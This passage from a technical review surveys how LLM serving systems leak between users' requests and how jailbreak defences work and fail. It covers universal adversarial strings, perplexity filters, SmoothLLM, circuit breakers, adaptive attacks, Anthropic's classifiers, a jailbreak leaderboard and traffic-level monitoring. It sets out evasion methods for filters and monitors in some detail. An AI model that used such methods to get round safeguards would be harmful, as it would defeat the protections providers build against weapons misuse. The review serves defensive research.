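All 269 leaks appear to have been accidental. They came from dynamic quantization, which saves memory by rounding numbers to 256 levels spread between the smallest and largest values present. In these models, that range covered the whole batch. If one user's values run from 0 to 2.55, the levels are 0.01 apart and a value of 0.37 stays 0.37. If another user's request adds a value of 255, the levels are 1 apart and the 0.37 becomes 0. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit, but the leaks show that isolation between users can fail even without experts or an attacker.

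### Rounding errors in current systems

Nearly all serving systems have a weaker dependency between requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the programs running on the chip split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. Other users' traffic affects the batch size and therefore the rounding in a request's calculations.

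These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge. Thinking Machines sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

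A system is batch-invariant if the result $F$ for a request $x$ is identical, to the last bit, in any two batches $B$ and $B'$:

$$F(x;B)=F(x;B')\quad\text{for all }B,B'$$

With programs that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test on a smaller model, using such programs raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *CoRun* (2026) instead gives the model batches of a repeatable shape, so that most of the faster programs can stay in use.

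Current systems still have the rounding dependency unless the operator removes it. The widely used serving program vLLM has a feature that does this, but it is in beta and off by default, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 school maths problems to another serving program, SGLang, at three levels of traffic. On SGLang's standard settings, the traffic level changed the wording of 790 answers from a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model and changed the final result in 33 cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, staying between 93.7% and 94.0%.

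Slower generation has been the main reason to leave batch invariance off. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took about 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method, which fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, added 8% to 11% on average. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large mixture-of-experts model, also describes batch-invariant programs with minimal overhead.

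Rounding is much less useful to an attacker than a full expert. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) notes that rounding passes no evidence from one request to another. An attacker might flip a close decision by changing the traffic, but would have little control over which way it went.

Batch-invariant arithmetic would not fix a capacity limit either. Xin and colleagues assume that a request's output depends mathematically only on its own input, and an expert that has reached capacity violates that assumption. But their results suggest that the open systems they tested don't have the capacity problem. The Qwen3 model gave identical results in different batches under both built-in modes, which would be unlikely if its router were dropping tokens to make room for others. Closed systems may use different routing.

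### New routing that depends on the batch

Some recent methods deliberately let requests affect each other's routing to save time. A chip has to fetch every expert that any token in the batch needs, and Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, calculate the expected number as

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{B}\right)$$

if each of $B$ tokens chooses $k$ of $N$ experts evenly. With eight of 128 experts per token, one token needs eight, but 16 tokens need about 82 between them. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 use 62% and 95% of all experts.

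Oncescu and colleagues' method guarantees each token a few of its highest-ranked experts, then fills its remaining places only with lower-ranked experts that the chip is already fetching for other tokens in the batch. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% on one Qwen3 model and 15% on a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) instead sets how many experts the chip may fetch for the whole batch.

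Results on a set of competition maths problems show how much a token can come to rely on experts borrowed from its neighbours:

| Model | Guaranteed experts | Accuracy without borrowing | Accuracy with borrowing | Ordinary routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 51.2% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | 80.6% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 17.5% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 | 81.9% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

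With only three guaranteed experts, most of the larger model's accuracy depends on which experts the other requests in the batch happen to need. An attacker who filled the batch with requests that used few or unsuitable experts might push a victim's accuracy towards the lower figure. These tests used ordinary benchmark questions, so they don't measure that risk, but guaranteeing five experts would greatly reduce how much accuracy an attacker could remove.

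### Faults in the serving software

Bugs in serving software can let one request affect another even when the model's design keeps them separate. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends many valid requests to vLLM and SGLang with varied timing and looks for signs that they interfere with each other. It found 15 suspected vulnerabilities, ten of which developers have confirmed.

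In one of them, a request could reuse stored computation from another user's request. Zhao and colleagues ran maths problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. Answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, some problems got fluent, well-formatted answers with the wrong result, and the server reported no error. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, since the first two conditions gave stable answers.

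This is stronger evidence of a practical danger than the expert attacks, because it needed neither an altered model nor control over the batch order. However, the attacker had little influence over what the victim saw. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the corrupted answers were bit-for-bit identical.

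## Why defences tested on one prompt at a time fail

Providers can isolate users in a serving batch by changing the routing or fixing the software. An adversarial string is harder to block because it arrives in the attacker's own prompt, where ordinary users can also write anything, so a defence has to tell the two apart. Researchers usually test a defence by making one string per request and trying it only on that request. An attacker can instead choose the string that works best across requests, or try many strings on each one, so a defence can be much weaker in use than in the test. Huang and colleagues found that on undefended Llama-3, the usual test gave a success rate of 2%, but the best string worked on 18% of requests.

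A defence that refused everything would stop every string, so the defender must also let ordinary prompts through. For a defence $D$, the problem is

$$\min_{D}\ \max_{s}\ \Pr_{x}\big[x\oplus s\ \text{gets past}\ D\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr_{u}\big[D\ \text{blocks}\ u\big]\leq\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a random harmful request, $u$ is a random ordinary prompt and $\varepsilon$ is the false-alarm rate that the provider accepts. The maximum covers every possible string, not only those in the test. The provider needs a very small $\varepsilon$ because attacks are rare. If a service receives 10 million prompts a day and 1,000 are attacks, a filter that blocks 1% of ordinary prompts will block about 100 of them for every attack it could catch.

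A defence that passes a single-prompt test might still hold up against universal strings. Whether it does depends on how it works.

### Filters for unnatural text

GCG's strings look like gibberish, and a filter can detect this by measuring perplexity. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if a language model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1/1,000. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites Alon and Kamfonas, who found that nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000.

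The perplexity formula averages over the whole prompt, so a long request can hide a short adversarial string. If 180 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt scores only about 30. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both kinds of filter, and both caught every string that GCG produced. When GCG's search also rewarded low perplexity, its strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter and sometimes passed the windowed one, but they jailbroke the model less often.

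Universality doesn't help a gibberish string get past such a filter, which can block it on any request. The weakness is that attackers can use strings that read more naturally. Hsu and colleagues measured the perplexity of JUMP's strings. With no limit on perplexity, the averages for five victim models ranged from about 370 to 980, so many of the strings would probably pass a threshold of 1,000. The researchers then made the search favour candidates with lower perplexity, and also tried starting it from handwritten templates. The table gives the success rate within ten attempts on held-out requests, with average perplexity in brackets:

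| Search | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 47.1% (977) | 39.4% (494) |
| Strictest limit | 15.4% (107) | 0.0% (85) |
| Strictest limit, starting from an AutoDAN template | 23.1% (128) | 49.0% (136) |
| JUMP++, starting from its own templates | 50.0% (119) | 64.4% (82) |

Even the loosest of the limit's three settings lowered the attack's success rate by 22 points on each model. On Llama-3, that setting also raised the average perplexity from 494 to 697, so some of the loss may come from variation between searches. Handwritten templates recovered much of the lost success. JUMP++ did better than the search with no limit, and its average perplexities were between about 80 and 125 across the five models.

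Other attacks produce text with even lower perplexity. GPTFuzzer, which varies handwritten templates, averaged 12 to 16 in the same experiments and jailbroke Vicuna-7B on 99% of requests within ten attempts. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records in its part of the test, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to evade it.

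Lowering the perplexity threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more prompts from ordinary users. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

### Random changes and defensive prompts

Optimised strings are often fragile as well as strange. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in GCG's suffixes could cut their success rate to below 1%, depending on the kind of change. Their defence makes several copies of each incoming prompt and changes random characters in each copy. It then gets a reply to every copy and has a judge decide which replies are jailbreaks. If more than half are, it returns one of them; otherwise it returns a harmless one.

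To calculate how well this works, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is $k$-unstable, which means that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that an altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model. With an odd number of copies $N$, the chance that the defence succeeds is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

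With five copies, the defence succeeds 94% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but only 32% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.4, which is less often than a single altered copy would. Voting amplifies whichever result is more likely, so the defence depends on the attacker's string being fragile. An attacker with many strings can look for one that survives more changes.

A large supply of strings may not include one that survives the defence. SmoothLLM reduced the success of AmpleGCG, which generates many suffixes for each request, to nearly zero. This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, since having many strings does not help an attacker if they all share the same weakness. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the guarantee's sharp cut-off at $k$ characters with a probability that the attack survives, which describes real suffixes better. But neither version of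 the guarantee protects against strings that survive character changes better than it assumes.

Fluent jailbreaks are usually more robust because they rely on the meaning of the whole prompt, which a few misspellings don't change. Pratap and colleagues found that random character changes even made such prompts succeed more often. One possible reason is that a defence that makes these changes occasionally produces a version that works better than the original, since Best-of-N jailbreaking uses much the same changes as an attack.

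A provider can also add text of its own to the prompt. Hsu and colleagues turned JUMP's search around to find a set of defensive prompts that make a model less likely to comply. They call this DUMP and compared it with SmoothLLM against AutoDAN, which evolves a handwritten jailbreak separately for each request. These are AutoDAN's success rates on held-out requests, as judged by Llama Guard:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
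|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 86% | 92% |
| DUMP | 72% | 80% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SmoothLLM. Hsu and colleagues changed only 5% of the characters, to keep the prompts readable, and chose a less harmful option from 50 altered inputs instead of taking a majority vote. DUMP had an advantage because the researchers optimised its prompts on AutoDAN's templates.

DUMP generalised across requests, lowering AutoDAN's success on Vicuna by 24 points on the training requests and by 21 on new ones. Most attacks still worked, and the experiment provides no evidence about other types of attack.

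### Blocking or training on known strings

A provider that discovers a string that works can block it on every request, which stops its reuse. But a 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $10^{90}$ possible forms, and a list of known strings covers only a few of them. To evade the list, an attacker can change one token, run the search again with a different random seed or draw a new suffix from a generator. Blocking strings that resemble known ones can catch small changes, but a new search may produce a string unlike any on the list.

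Training the model to refuse known strings should cover more, because the model may learn something that they have in common. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ be low when model $\theta$ refuses. Training on a fixed collection $K$ minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{j}\sum_{s\in K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta;\,x_j\oplus s)$$

while protection against a whole region of strings $S$ requires

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{j}\max_{s\in S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta;\,x_j\oplus s)$$

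The second objective needs a new search for the worst string each time the model changes, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. The first needs no further searches, but it doesn't limit how badly the model does on strings outside the collection. For example, after Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the image classifier on ten universal patterns, a new pattern still fooled it most of the time. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack in the search.

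Tests with a fixed collection of attacks have the same limitation. According to *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, most safety benchmarks use one. In their 21 scenarios, an attacking model can read the defender's replies and try again. When they counted only its first attempt, as in a test with fixed attacks, it succeeded at most 1% of the time.

One existing defence, Erase-and-Check, does cover a whole region of prompts. As Pratap and colleagues describe it, the defence deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a limit of $d$, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, one of the versions is the original request alone, so the defence detects harmful requests with such a suffix at least as often as the filter detects them without one. This holds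 for universal strings and for those nobody has discovered yet.

The guarantee comes with more false alarms. With $d=20$, the filter checks 21 versions of every prompt, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of texts could block up to about 10% of ordinary prompts if each mistake falls on a different prompt. The guarantee also covers only harmful text with something added at the end. In a fluent jailbreak, the request is part of the surrounding story or role-play, so deleting the ending does not expose it. When Pratap and colleagues increased the number of deleted tokens, the success rate of their fluent prompts did not change.

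### Defences that change the model's activations

If transferable strings work by suppressing refusal, changing how the model represents harmful requests might be a better defence than looking for particular strings. Circuit breakers are the best-known attempt. The developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their original values, while its activations on ordinary text stay nearly the same. If a string gets the model to start a harmful answer, the changed activations should prevent the model from continuing it coherently.

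Circuit breakers did very well in single-prompt tests. On Llama-3-8B, GCG strings made for individual HarmBench requests succeeded only 2.5% of the time, although the attacker had white-box access. An attack that edited the model's input vectors directly, which no user can do, succeeded 9.6% of the time. But Huang and colleagues made 50 strings on ordinary Llama-3, and the best of them worked on 25% of requests, ten times the rate of the single-prompt GCG attack. For 65% of requests, at least one of the 50 strings worked.

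Choosing a string across requests doesn't explain the whole difference, because the search that produced these strings also penalised the refusal direction. A fair comparison would use the best of 50 ordinary GCG strings, but Huang and colleagues don't report that figure for the protected model. They do report one for AutoDAN, whose best string worked on 34% of AdvBench requests with its ordinary objective and 46% with the refusal penalty added. A well-chosen string can therefore work on many requests even without the penalty, though AutoDAN starts from handwritten text, which may transfer better than GCG's gibberish.

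Circuit breakers can also harm ordinary use. Wertheizer and colleagues trained their own versions and sent them harmless prompts that look dangerous. The protected Llama-3 gave garbled replies to 77.1% of them, the protected Mistral to 22.1%, and a publicly released version of the protected Mistral to 83.1%. Counting refusals doesn't reveal this problem because garbled replies are not refusals.

The strongest counter-evidence to the argument comes from AnchorRep, the defence that Wertheizer and colleagues designed. It trains a small add-on to the model using 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial strings. One part of the training compares the model with a second, unchanged model, the anchor. For each model, the researchers make a table $K$ of how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts, and then calculate

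$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_1,K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_1,K_1)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K_2,K_2)}}$$

HSIC measures how closely two tables agree, so CKA works rather like a correlation. It is 1 when the two models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Training lowers CKA, usually on harmful prompts. Other parts of the training move harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and keep the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original.

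When strings were used on requests they were not made for, AnchorRep cut their success rate on Mistral-7B from 51.3% to 1.8% (about eight of 435 attempts). Strings from searches that had stopped early never succeeded. A defence developed without any of the strings can therefore work across prompts. The other models in the study had little cross-prompt transfer even without the defence, so the evidence comes mainly from one vulnerable model.

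The rest of AnchorRep's training seems to be enough to stop the strings without the CKA part, which helps to limit false alarms. When Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral without the CKA part, the strings failed just as completely, but the model refused 32.4 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the original Mistral did. With the CKA part at its chosen strength, the increase was 4.1 points. These results cast doubt on their argument that AnchorRep works because it breaks up a pattern that many models share.

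The defence still caused false alarms. On a second test of harmless prompts, the protected Vicuna's refusal rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than before. The defence also causes what the researchers call hollow compliance, where the model gives a fluent answer with no usable content, such as a description of an invented device. This is good when the request is harmful. If it also happened on a harmless question, the user would get a confident but useless answer, which would not be counted as either a refusal or a garbled reply.

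The defence was much less effective when Wertheizer and colleagues ran attacks directly against the protected models, with 100 requests per attack:

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, protected | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76% | 40% | 86% | 54% |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 2% | 48% | 10% |
| PAIR | 76% | 66% | 54% | 40% |
| TAP | 58% | 58% | 70% | 56% |
| Changes to the input vectors | 82% | 40% | 94% | 88% |

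AutoDAN nearly stopped working, but PAIR and TAP, which use another model to rewrite the request, lost much less effectiveness. Their rewrites change the meaning of the prompt, and *HARC* found that a request rewritten by PAIR can succeed without suppressing the refusal direction.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The results for AnchorRep depend on whether the attacker made the strings before or after the defence was in place. These are the success rates of GCG strings on the protected Mistral:

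| When the strings were made | Tried on their own request | Tried on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 2% | 1.8% |
| Against the protected model | 40% | not tested |

A defence can fail in two separate ways. It can fail to generalise across prompts, so that a fixed string works on many requests even though the attacker knows nothing about the defence. It can also fail against an adaptive attacker, who finds working strings by running a new search against the defended system. AnchorRep did well against fixed strings and poorly against adaptive attackers. Circuit breakers had the opposite result in the HarmBench comparison. New GCG strings made for single requests rarely worked against them, but one string made on a different version of the model worked on a quarter of the requests.

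The success rate of new strings against circuit breakers was low because the attack was weak. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write better attacks on another, and succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers. Their study covered 12 published defences of four types: defensive prompts, training against known attacks, filters, and methods that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of these defences, but rose above 90% for most of them once the attackers adapted.

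In each attack, a program or a person repeatedly proposed candidates, scored the results and used the most promising to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues chose the version of this process most likely to work against each defence and gave it a great deal of computing power. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human succeeded on every task.

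The results don't rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests for different defences and several were meant to stop prompt injections, not jailbreaks. Some conditions also favoured the attacker. In the attacks on filters, for example, the automated search had access to the filter's confidence score for whether each prompt was hostile, which a provider could hide. Even the most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks.

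Attackers did not always need detailed knowledge of a defence. One of the 12 defences runs the model a second time with a different task to check whether hidden instructions still control what it does. A search that used no information about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and a search tailored to it succeeded 95%. Much of the failure therefore came from using a stronger search than the defence's designers had used.

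The study is strong evidence that defences fail against determined attackers, but it did not measure how many requests each successful attack would work on. A defence that forces attackers to search again for every request is still useful, because each search takes time and sends suspicious prompts to the provider. That advantage disappears if one search produces a string that works on every request.

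The untested case in the table, new strings tried on other requests, is therefore important to measure. Researchers could measure it by repeating Huang and colleagues' 50-by-50 test with strings made against a protected model. For AnchorRep on Mistral, 40 of 100 new GCG strings work on their own requests. If even one of them also worked on most of the other requests, the 1.8% would be a poor measure of how safe the protected model is.

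## Defences that look beyond the single prompt

One successful search may give an attacker a string that works on every request, so a good test of a defence is whether anyone can find such a string. Some developers now design their safeguards to pass that test. A provider can also try to detect the search, because an attacker who experiments on a live system usually fails many times before succeeding, and the provider has a record of those failures.

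### Classifiers designed against universal jailbreaks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses separate classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 2025 system had one classifier that read only the user's prompt and another that read only the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this. Some scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text. Others had the model reply in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

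The replacement is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks the reply against the prompt as the model writes it, and can cut the reply off partway through. Using a capable classifier to read everything takes a lot of compute, and this version needed 50% more than the old pair.

To reduce the cost, the final system starts with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the protected model has already computed. At each token $t$, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations $a_t$ from all layers. During training, it averages this score over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word does not set it off:

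$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w\cdot a_{t-k}+b\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per token than a small separate classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores:

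$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 combine to −0.7, and the exchange goes through. This allows a harmless exchange that the probe alone would have blocked. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes from the classifier.

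In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The last section's example had 1,000 attacks among 10 million prompts. At a 0.05% rate, the system would refuse at most about 5,000 ordinary prompts, or five for every attack. A filter that blocks 1% would refuse about 100 for every attack.

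Anthropic also paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call a method high-risk if it answers more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They compared four systems:

| System | Attempts | High-risk methods | Methods answering all eight | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
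|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no one found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Its clearest improvement is that it costs less to run, though it refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The evidence that it is harder to break is weak. At the third system's rate of discovery, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 high-risk methods on average, and would find one or none about half the time. At the first system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the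 payment rules and half of the questions.

Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system with substantial effort and automated tools, so a zero in the table also does not mean that no one could find one.

Other developers have adopted similar designs. Google DeepMind published one in the same month, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from Reflection AI, describes a probe trained to detect help with cyberattacks. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. However, the researchers set it to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, a much looser limit than Anthropic's.

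Relying on a probe for the first stage is risky because an exchange that it misses never reaches the second. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an attack had adapted to evade it. With a threshold meant to block 1% of one collection of harmless prompts, the same probe blocked 26% of another. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces many false alarms to sensitive technical terms in harmless contexts. A probe with a low average false-alarm rate can therefore have a much higher rate for chemists and biologists.

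### How leading models compare

Anthropic tested its own system on its own questions. Comparing companies requires running the same attacks on all of their models, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did for the research non-profit FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected, mostly from public sources, 67 building blocks of jailbreaks that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose 500 more by hand.

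The test questions covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on all 360 questions would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the combinations in stages. To advance in an area, a combination had to work on at least four of eight questions, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers ran the remaining combinations on all 72 questions in that area and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. This standard is less strict than Anthropic's, which required answers to all eight questions.

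| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks. The expert's combinations did best in the areas where random search had done well, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

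The exact numbers are less certain. An attack counted as successful only if three automated judges agreed that the reply was compliant, relevant and specific. Checked against 600 human labels, the judges wrongly passed 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If they missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of questions would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. So the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and the judges could have missed a universal jailbreak on the other two models.

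Finding no universal jailbreaks in a random sample also doesn't rule them out. If 300,000 of the 100 million combinations (0.3%) were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The test also excluded every attack that searches against its target, including GCG, because running them at this scale would be too expensive. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore describes the results as a minimum standard, not proof of safety. The announcement also says that the $58 attack on Grok worked in every area, but according to the paper, $58 is the cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and most of those found at random worked in only one.

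In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI reported a more extreme case in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests, but a single short piece of text, reused unchanged, raised that to as much as 99.4%. The model's reliable refusal of plain requests was therefore almost no indication of how it would respond to a universal attack, as Meade and colleagues had found with much older models.

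A model without a known universal jailbreak may still have narrower ones. The US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. According to *adversarial tales*, by the security company F5, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model has similar ones. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and the model returned with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks after its return, so the zero in the table presumably describes the version with the new classifier.

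### Updating detectors as attacks change

A classifier that works when a provider installs it may not work a year later, because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this happens. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

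Retraining the detector every week reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% when it was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts. This required no new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself and added them to its training data as if the labels were correct. This worked as well as having people label every prompt.

This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's detector could still catch most of the next week's attacks. Against a completely new kind of attack, the method could make detection worse, because a detector that labels the attack as harmless will then train on that mistake. The collection contains only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector. An attacker who searches for prompts that evade the current detector could change the attacks much faster than jailbreaks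 changed in 2023.

For new attacks, Piet and colleagues propose a second method called Active Monitoring. When the model has given a harmful reply, the system asks a language model to separate the suspected jailbreak text $e$ from the request that came with it. It then combines $e$ with ten other harmful requests, $p_1$ to $p_{10}$, and calculates how often the combination works:

$$u(e)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}J(e\oplus p_i)$$

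$J$ is 1 if the model gives a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This is the universality of the suspected string, measured on ten prompts. A string that works on eight of ten unrelated requests is probably the cause of the harmful replies, but if it works on only one, the original request may have been an easy one.

Active Monitoring needs no training and doesn't depend on what a string looks like, which makes it a rare case where universality helps the defender. It detected GCG and AutoDAN strings unlike anything in the detector's training data. However, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks even when allowed to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, which is 20 times the share that Anthropic's system flagged. It also finds a string only after the string has worked at least once. Piet and colleagues think its higher rate of false alarms might make it unsuitable for retraining detectors automatically,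 but that it could alert human analysts to possible new threats.

### Signs of a search

The defences described so far judge each exchange separately, even when developers test them on many questions. An attacker can therefore send one variation after another until the classifier lets one through. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, cites an automated attack by Davies and colleagues that defeated even the strongest single-interaction classifiers. However, such a search sends many similar requests and triggers many flags along the way.

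Traffic-level monitoring looks for flags and similarities across requests. Some papers call it batch-level monitoring, but the requests need not share a prompt or run on the same chip. Many near-copies of already refused prompts are a strong sign that an attacker is searching for one that works, according to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026). Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success but also give the provider more evidence of the attack.

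Researchers first proposed stateful defences for image classifiers, from about 2018. An attacker without access to a classifier's weights can submit slightly altered copies of a picture and learn from each answer. A stateful defence remembers earlier queries and flags a user whose new picture is too close to a previous one. Language models are harder to protect in this way, as Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. An attacker can reword a request completely while keeping its meaning. Honest users also often send language models similar requests, whereas few would send an image classifier hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

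### Counting flags

The simplest form of traffic-level monitoring counts how often the existing classifier flags each account. Suppose the classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests, independently of each other, and 20% of the requests an attacker sends while searching. After 200 requests, an honest account averages 0.1 flags and an attacker's account averages 40. The attacker's requests together are overwhelming evidence of an attack, even though each one is weak evidence on its own.

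The provider still needs a threshold, because a few honest accounts will collect several flags by bad luck. If an account expects $\lambda$ flags, the chance that it gets at least $c$ is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{at least } c \text{ flags})\approx 1-\sum_{j=0}^{c-1}\frac{\lambda^{j}e^{-\lambda}}{j!}$$

For an honest account, $\lambda$ is 0.1. With ten million such accounts, the thresholds give these results:

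| Flags needed for review | Honest accounts caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 950,000 |
| 2 | about 47,000 |
| 3 | about 1,500 |
| 4 | about 40 |
| 5 | about 1 |

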